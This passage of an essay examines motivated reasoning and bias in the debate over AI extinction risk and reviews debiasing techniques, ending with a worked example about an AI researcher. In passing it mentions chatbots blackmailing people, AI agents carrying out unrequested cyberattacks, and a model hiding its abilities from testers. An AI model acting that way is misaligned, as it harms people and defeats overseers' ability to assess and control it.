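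We usually don't know whether an expert has a motive. If we think an expert is equally likely to be impartial or motivated, we should expect them to say "safe" 85% of the time when the technology is safe and 40% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is about 2.1, so hearing "safe" raises our credence that the technology is safe from 50% to 68%.

Agreement among experts can also mislead. If five motivated experts formed their opinions independently, their combined ratio would be 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6, enough to move the listener from 50% to 88%. But if they all work for the same company and hope for the same bonus, they will tend to be wrong together, and five reassurances may provide little more evidence than one.

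### Judging the argument instead of the person

A speaker's reliability matters most when the listener has heard only their conclusion. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that a liar's argument may be valid even though their testimony deserves little credit. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives 90% credence to a famous geologist's bare assertion about rocks, and 10% to an equally surprising one from a delinquent fourteen-year-old. If both had explained their reasoning in full, who they were would matter much less.

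Readers can rarely check an argument about existential risk this completely. A consultant once analysed the cost-effectiveness of a new medical device for the company developing it. Rereading the published paper about ten years later, the consultant saw that nearly every choice had slightly favoured the device. Peer reviewers had noticed nothing, because each estimate was reasonable on its own, and the consultant had felt objective throughout. A forecast about AI contains many such choices, and readers who can't check them all are partly relying on the author's testimony, even if the author shows every step.

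People also choose which arguments to present. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions a juror who knows a lawyer will call only experts who help her side. The juror can reasonably discount the experts' testimony without thinking any of them is biased. Similarly, a reader who learns about AI only from its developers, or only from campaigners against it, should expect a one-sided selection of arguments, even if everyone is sincere.

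### Motives for believing in doom

Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking. Someone who has predicted catastrophe for twenty years will look foolish if it never comes. Their friends probably share the belief, and their salary may come from donors who share it too. They may believe they are helping to save the world, which would make their life seem far more important than most people's. If their estimate of the risk fell to one in a million, they could lose all of this. Even people with no connection to the field may welcome a frightening forecast if they already dislike technological change.

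These motives could distort public debate a good deal, because the people who have them write much of what others read about extinction. So we can't treat people who worry about extinction as impartial judges of those who don't.

The accusation came up in online discussion of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One reader blamed the specialists' high estimates on the "giant financial and status incentive" for safety researchers to exaggerate. Another replied that anyone who wanted money and fame could find a thousand better careers. The first reader answered that the researchers' jobs still depend on the risk being high. A third objected that one could just as easily accuse AI developers of playing the danger down, or make the same charge about nuclear war or climate change. This objection seems right, because we can learn little about any one disagreement from an explanation that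 fits them all equally well.

Concern about status can also lower a worried person's estimate. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above Toby Ord's figure of 10% for fear of seeming even crazier.

A second exchange began with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which attacks Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett and colleagues complain that the book relies on parables and makes no testable predictions about existing AI, and they think its method is closer to theology than to science. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited cases of chatbots blackmailing people or praising Hitler as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are recognisably human and rare.

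Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that hopes to eventually automate all valuable work, so one reader doubted that they were arguing in good faith. Another pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, pays him $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that it might lose its donors if the two men announced that the risk was tiny. Others answered that such salaries are ordinary in the AI industry and that Soares, a former Google engineer, could easily find other work, while the founders of Mechanize might become billionaires.

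Barnett said he had been arguing publicly against AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. The company therefore probably didn't give him his opinion, but it could still make the opinion harder to give up. Yudkowsky wrote that someone had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so he would feel free to change his mind. He had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for a rush to build AI, that making AI safe might need separate work. In the early 2020s he announced that this work probably wouldn't be finished in time. Both changes were towards greater concern, so they don't show that donors would have stayed if he had become less worried.

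One participant regretted that readers had written so much about money and so little about the essay's argument. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders, and their own essay deserves the same fairness. They claim, for example, that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and anyone can check that claim against the record, regardless of who profits from it. The record has become less reassuring since they wrote, because OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks in 2026, although a cyberattack is much less serious than a plot to kill everyone.

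### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, criticises Yudkowsky's judgement without mentioning money. He argues that Yudkowsky has repeatedly made dramatic predictions with too much confidence, so people shouldn't defer to his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone.

In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected people to misuse it with catastrophic results. In 2001 he thought his institute's small team would build an AI more capable than people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement having a crucial insight and writing an AI that rapidly improves itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, and Garfinkel thinks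 later progress looks more like Hanson's picture. Part of Yudkowsky's prediction looks more accurate now than when Garfinkel wrote, because AI now speeds up its own development, though this has happened in very large companies with enormous amounts of computing power.

Garfinkel says that he picked unfavourable examples, that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better, and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the earliest prediction. Garfinkel later accepted that he hadn't adequately defended his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky.

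The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who open up a new subject will always have a mixed record, while cautious people escape criticism by making no bold claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his general outlook very seriously. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker isn't necessarily good at assigning probabilities, and added that one way to reach an idea before everyone else is to be too confident too early. Given both points, it makes sense to read Yudkowsky's arguments without adopting his probability estimate.

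Garfinkel's examples also suggest another explanation for Yudkowsky's early neglect of existential risk. Yudkowsky's hopes for technology gave way to fear of nanotechnology and then of AI, but his forecasts remained dramatic and confident. He may make such forecasts out of habit, whether or not he wants them to come true. If so, that is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of his present certainty, but not a reason to adopt the opposite view. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he considers extremely high.

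### Whether the two sides are equally motivated

People on both sides of the debate about AI risk have motives, which can reinforce each other or conflict. Someone who sells AI and enjoys working on it has financial, professional and emotional reasons to hope that it is safe. Many people who warn about AI also love technology and would like it to cure the diseases of people they care about. One of them, who spent years studying cognitive biases, describes a huge temptation to overrate the arguments for safety and say "let's build it!" Loyalty to worried friends pushes such a person to estimate the risk as high, but hope pushes the other way. The researcher thinks that, on average, motivated reasoning about AI favours the conclusion that it is safe.

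That may be true of people who build AI, who can also make far more money from it than most of their critics can from warning about it. But opposing motives don't necessarily cancel out, and nobody has measured them. Barnett thinks social circles influence people much more than money does, and a circle of worried people could be just as influential as a circle of enthusiasts. Someone employed to warn about extinction might easily care more about keeping their job and community than about a vague hope for better medicine. Most of the public has no career at stake on either side, so neither accusation fits them well.

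Researchers could test for social motives by asking the same people for signed and anonymous estimates. If worried specialists gave lower figures anonymously, that would suggest their colleagues were pushing their public estimates up. If they gave higher figures, fear of seeming crazy would better explain the gap. The same test would work for employees of AI companies. It would miss people who have sincerely talked themselves into a belief, since they would give the same answer either way. To detect them, researchers could collect every forecast each group had made, including the dull ones, and check whether the errors leaned the way its members would have wanted.

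### Debunking other people and oneself

Ballantyne concludes that we seldom have good enough grounds to discount someone's opinion as biased. We can't argue that the risk is high and that anyone who denies it must therefore be biased, because we could dismiss every opponent on every subject in the same way. Diagnosing bias is more reasonable when people reject overwhelming evidence, as members of the Flat Earth Society do, but the evidence about human extinction isn't overwhelming in either direction.

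To argue that someone is biased, we often point to something that usually biases people. If a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and we learn that he is Aksel's father, we can reasonably discount his opinion. But Ballantyne adds that the father might be a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Similarly, an AI company's employee has a financial reason to play down danger, but might also have spent years looking for dangerous flaws in its systems. Critics tend to overlook that experience when they point to the salary. The same method can also be used against critics whose own jobs depend on the risk being high.

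People who feel sure that they are unbiased may instead conclude from this that their opponents are biased. Ballantyne quotes the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who thinks he has more self-knowledge than many academics and can therefore sometimes discount their disagreement. Fumerton admits that he risks sounding like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne thinks most people reason this way but are less candid about it.

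The bias blind spot makes this reasoning unsafe. People look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, where they usually can't detect it, but judge others by their behaviour. They also assume that a well-informed, objective person would agree with them. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw the US president as more self-interested than supporters of the invasion did.

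Ballantyne compares a confident thinker to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's judgement without making them feel any less clear-headed. A pilot who knows this shouldn't trust their fuel calculations just because they seem right, and needs an oxygen detector or some other independent check. Likewise, a researcher needs some check on their motives besides their own conscience.

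Ballantyne concludes that if we can't show our opponents are biased, we should usually be less confident in our own view. It is hard to say how far this should move people who disagree about existential risk. After the eight-week collaboration that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the worried group stood at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. A simple average is about 10%. But if we average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root, we get

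√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%

The simple average halves the worried group's estimate and multiplies the sceptics' by more than 80. Averaging the odds changes each group's odds by a factor of about 14. Neither method is obviously fairer, so people who agree to be modest can still disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 10%.

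## What helps a person take a risk at its real size

People who learn that their judgement may be biased usually resolve to be more objective, which doesn't help much. More specific remedies sometimes work, but each addresses a particular failure. A method for judging evidence fairly won't help someone who refuses to look at any, and a vivid picture of disaster won't help someone who is already frightened but hasn't changed their plans. Most of the experiments below concern health, crime or everyday judgement, so applying them to existential risk involves some guesswork.

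### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared two instructions for reducing bias. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible and others to consider the opposite. For a piece of research, this meant asking themselves whether they would have judged it the same way if it had reached the other conclusion. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both experiments, one in which people evaluated new evidence on a social issue and one in which they tested an impression of someone's personality.

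Someone who has just accepted a reassuring report on AI can imagine that the same data and methods had led to an alarming conclusion. If they would then have checked how the researchers chose their cases, they should check now. They should test alarming reports the same way, by imagining a reassuring conclusion.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that this may work simply because people who consider two answers split the difference. That helps when the truth lies in the middle, but it could badly mislead someone thinking about extinction. A person who believes the risk is 1% and imagines that it might be 50% would settle on about 25% without learning anything.

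Later experiments have found that considering the opposite has modest effects. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high figure that tended to raise their ratings. Considering the opposite lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%, but made no clear difference to their ratings of its service.

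Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, tested a similar idea on 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read about a real murder in a Dutch park, for which a court had convicted an innocent man. They then received new evidence that left him at most seven minutes to find two children, commit the crime and escape. Some officers listed how this evidence supported their first answer, and others listed how it contradicted that answer. Both groups thought the man about equally likely to be guilty, but the officers who had looked for contradictions were more likely to propose next steps that could prove them wrong.

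Considering the opposite may be most useful because it leads people to look for evidence against their own views. Paying people to be right helps only when extra effort can make them more accurate, and looking for such evidence is that kind of effort. A researcher who considers the opposite might keep the same estimate today but read something next week that changes it.

### Audiences and debates

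Having to explain a judgement can also make people more careful, depending on who is listening. In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards that view. If they have already committed themselves to an opinion, they mostly look for better ways to defend it.

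Giving reasons isn't enough. Zenker et al. (2016) asked Swedish judges to assess how far a witness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Having to give reasons slightly improved the professional judges' assessments and made the lay judges' assessments worse.

An AI researcher who explains their risk estimate to colleagues at the same company, or to an online forum of worried people, knows what the audience would like to hear. It would be better to explain it to a statistician from another field, especially if the researcher asks for the meeting before settling on a number.

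Arguing the other side, a seemingly stronger version of considering the opposite, can bias a person towards that side. The economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. They reported in 2022 that debaters' beliefs about the facts moved towards the side they had to defend, and that debaters became more confident in its case. The effect persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides, and when the payment for accuracy was increased tenfold.

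Someone who argues against their own view will probably move away from it, whether or not it was right. This shift could offset wishful thinking, but it would be the right size only by luck. It is safer to use the exercise to find arguments, give each side equal time, and wait until another day to decide. The debates also suggest that people who defend a position for a living, whether at an AI company or in a campaign against one, partly persuade themselves.

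### Leaving a line of retreat

Better ways of weighing evidence won't help someone who avoids thinking about a frightening possibility at all. Yudkowsky suggests that such a person first ask what they would do if it were true, and only then ask whether it is. He calls this leaving oneself a line of retreat, after the military advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who may lose their job. They work out how long their savings would last, look at what other jobs are available and plan their next steps before they estimate the chance of being laid off. By then a bad answer is less frightening, so they have less reason to avoid it. He adds that planning for a possibility doesn't mean conceding that it is likely.

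People can live with a high risk of extinction, which is usually all they have to face today, even though extinction itself seems to leave nowhere to retreat to. They might change jobs, give money, spend more time with their children or carry on much as before. Someone like Bengio, who feared that his life's work had done harm, could retreat to a plan for doing useful work.

Asking someone to picture another reality isn't meant to show that the feared thing is real, and a commenter on *Seq Rerun Leave a Line of Retreat* was right that it isn't much of an argument. A more serious weakness is that there seems to be no direct experimental test of the exercise.

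A line of retreat can also make a change of mind too comfortable. In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes his Friendly AI project as such a retreat from his own mistake. It let him admit the mistake so gradually that he kept most of his plans in 2001, when he later thought he had needed to "halt, melt and catch fire". Someone who uses the technique should therefore decide when the retreat has to begin.

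### Self-affirmation

People may also avoid a warning because it implies that they have been foolish or done harm. According to self-affirmation theory, they become less defensive if they first remind themselves of something else they value, typically by writing a short essay about it. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that this made people slightly more accepting of health messages (by 0.17 standard deviations) and somewhat more likely to change their behaviour (0.32).

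Results from other studies are mixed. Paul Hanselman and colleagues repeated a large school experiment in which such essays had improved the grades of minority pupils. They used the same procedures in the same district but found no benefit, and known differences between the studies couldn't explain why. Grades are very different from defensiveness about a warning, but the failure to reproduce the benefit is a reason not to expect too much from the essays.

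*The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs* notes that affirmation doesn't work if the value people write about matters less to them than the one under threat. A scientist whose whole identity rests on AI research might have trouble finding a more important value to write about.

When affirmation does work, it seems to make people more open-minded, but not necessarily more worried. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* points out that researchers have mostly tested affirmation with strong messages that people ought to accept. An open-minded reader may be more likely to reject advice that seems unreasonable, which is an advantage for someone who wants an accurate view of a risk.

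### Fear and something to do about it

Campaigners often try to frighten people into action, and on average this works a little. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. About 58% of the time, a random person who saw such a message will be closer to what it recommends than a random person who didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

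Frightening messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. Such advice can say that an action works ("the vaccine prevents tetanus") or that the reader is able to take it ("getting vaccinated is easy"). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analyzed the two separately across 158 comparisons. Messages that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people they were able to take the action made no detectable difference.

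These two analyses share an author and many experiments, so they don't independently confirm each other. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter criteria, which left six studies, all measuring behaviour. In those studies, a threat changed what people did only when they also had an effective response available. Evidence on behaviour is scarce elsewhere too. Only one of the 54 papers reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

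This approach is hard to apply to existential risk. A vaccine protects the person who takes it, but a letter to a politician hardly changes anyone's chance of surviving, and a campaigner can't truthfully claim that such a small action will save the world. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health. Those about the environment or society, which are closer to existential risk, had an average effect of only 0.06.

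The research gives some indirect support to the line of retreat, since the messages it studies also pair a threat with something to do about it. But it measures whether people follow a recommendation, and a message can get them to do that by making them overestimate the danger.

### Believing now what you expect to believe later

Someone who accepts that a danger is real but feels nothing about it can try to imagine the disaster concretely, as in Yudkowsky's exercise of picturing a world governed by fixed laws in which it happens. This can make the danger feel real, but it can also inflate their estimate of the risk.

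In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith proposes a way to use the reactions people expect to have later. When he first heard of AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed. He came to accept the argument, but while he could picture nuclear war as charred cities, he couldn't picture AI killing anyone. Years later, new AI models alarmed him even though he had expected them to be about that good, because he had only then begun to feel a risk he already believed in.

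Carlsmith's proposal rests on a rule of probability. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a coming AI model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they expect to put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence now should be

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42

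If they say 10% today because the model is still far away, they are ignoring a change of mind that they can already predict.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. This implied a risk of about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65) if such AI arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than an 8% risk would suggest.

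The rule also limits how much more worried people can expect to become. The chance that a credence will grow to x times its present size can't be more than 1/x, because otherwise the average of the later credences would exceed the present one. Someone who puts a risk at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10%. But small rises can be quite predictable. Suppose a traveller on a river faces an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If a sign will appear whenever there is no waterfall, and only then, the traveller can be 80% sure of not seeing it, and the risk will then rise to 10%.

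This is sound only if the later judgement will be better than the present one. Carlsmith gives the example of a person afraid of flying who knows that, once on board, they will think a crash much more likely. They shouldn't raise their estimate now, because they will have learned nothing about the aircraft. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self's judgement about AI, because that self will have seen more of it. He also thinks that if his future self turns out to be calmer, he should take that as evidence.

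A person can also trust the later judgement in part. If someone thinks that 15 of the 50 percentage points in the first example would be panic, they can use 35% instead:

0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30

People can't easily tell in advance how much of their future reaction to a risk will be panic. They can check by asking what they will have learned by then. Learning that an AI system can run a laboratory without help would be a reason to worry more, but finding it horrible to watch would not be.

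### Thresholds and outside reviewers

A person may have a vivid and accurate sense of the danger and still not change their plans. *A theory-based online health behavior intervention for new university students* treats accepting a warning and acting on it as separate steps. It uses self-affirmation for the first and implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", for the second. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans and found that they improved people's success in reaching their goals by about 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

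A threshold written down in advance, such as "if my credence in catastrophe passes 15%, I will leave this project", is an implementation intention for changing one's mind. Most of the evidence on implementation intentions is about much smaller goals, such as exercising or taking medicine. A credence threshold is also easier to evade than a plan to take a pill, because the person who would have to act also estimates the credence. Someone who doesn't want to leave can keep their estimate at 14% for years. The plan is better if it also includes events that other people can observe, such as outside testers finding that a model hid its abilities from them. If the person later wants to raise the threshold, they should have to explain why to somebody else.

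Whoever judges a plan's risks should have no stake in the plan. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* notes that people are less prone to underestimate how long a task will take when someone else is doing it. After a wrongful conviction in a park murder case, the Dutch police began asking an investigator from outside the team to challenge its theory in complex cases. The outsider checks whether the team has followed up other explanations and had good reasons for rejecting them. Lenz and colleagues describe the evidence on this practice as mixed. It can encourage reflection, but the effects are subtle and depend heavily on whether the team's leader is open to criticism.

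For AI, it is also hard to find a reviewer who understands the work and has nothing to gain. Two reviewers with opposing biases may be the best available substitute.

### A researcher at 10%

Suppose Maya works on making AI models more capable. Two years ago she put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 2%, and she now puts it at 10%. A 10% chance means an expected loss of 800 million lives, but she has never reconsidered her job.

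She should start with her plans, because her estimate is already high. Before looking at it again, she asks what would persuade her to move to safety research, which pays less. She decides that she would go if it saved at least 50 lives in expectation. She guesses that her work there would remove one ten-millionth of the danger. If p is her credence in catastrophe, the move would save

p × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800p lives

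This reaches 50 when p is 6.25%. She passed that point sometime in the past two years without noticing, so her job conflicts with her values unless one of these figures is wrong.

To check her estimate, she goes back over the last few papers that influenced her and asks how she would have judged each one if it had reached the opposite conclusion. She finds that she accepted an alarming paper too easily, and lowers her estimate to 9%.

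She also notices that she keeps putting off thinking about her job, because she is afraid of learning that she has wasted ten years. So she plans what she would do if that turned out to be true. She works out whether she could pay her mortgage on a lower salary, looks at the jobs available, and finds that safety teams need people who know how to train models. Writing for ten minutes about something she values more than her career might also help a little, and would do no harm.

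The danger still doesn't feel real to her, so she asks what she expects to believe later. She thinks there is a 60% chance that within three years AI will do her whole job unaided. In that case she expects to put the risk at 25%, but thinks five of those points would be fright. If it doesn't happen, she expects to say 5%. Her credence now should be

0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

Her estimates of 9%, 10% and 14% are all above the 6.25% threshold, so choosing between them doesn't affect the decision. But the decision does depend on her estimate that she would remove one ten-millionth of the danger. If she would remove only one hundred-millionth, the threshold would be 62.5%, and she would be right to stay. She should therefore ask an outside reviewer to concentrate on that estimate, and to consider how much her present work adds to the danger. The reviewer should be someone who neither works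 for her company nor hopes to recruit her.

Maya may keep her job. If she does, someone else will have checked her reason, and she can write down which events would make her reconsider.

### Overcorrection and distress

All of these remedies can make a person overcorrect. Someone who considers the opposite only after good news will develop a bias towards bad news. Someone whose low estimate was already sound will make it worse by raising it to allow for a bias they don't have.

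Fear also changes how people interpret evidence. The forum essay *most people should probably feel safe most of the time* quotes the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby on a person alone at night who fears a stalker. The person hears every creak and needs less evidence before reacting, and so detects more real threats but also has more false alarms.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 warnings are real. A calm reader might recognise 8 of them and wrongly believe 50 of the others, while a frightened reader might recognise 9 and wrongly believe 300. Catching one more real danger is easily worth the extra false alarms if each alarm leads to an hour of reading, but if each leads the reader to abandon a career or give away their savings, fear has made them a much worse judge of what to do.

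Distress has drawbacks even when the danger is real. Carlsmith warns that making a catastrophe more vivid isn't always productive, and that staying motivated and avoiding depression is a separate skill. He also cautions people against treating AI as an emergency that justifies using up everything they have. Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, says an intelligent character in an apocalypse story would gain nothing by amplifying their distress and making dramatic bad decisions. He tries not to act like the character a clichéd author would write.

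People have good reason not to dwell on an existential risk once they have adjusted their plans to account for it. Thinking about it again every evening provides no new evidence and may make them less able to do anything useful. Most people can do little about these risks, so the right adjustment may be small, perhaps a donation or a vote. They can set a date to reconsider, decide what news would make them do so sooner, and otherwise leave the subject alone. This differs from avoiding the subject because it is unpleasant only if they do reconsider when the date or the news arrives.
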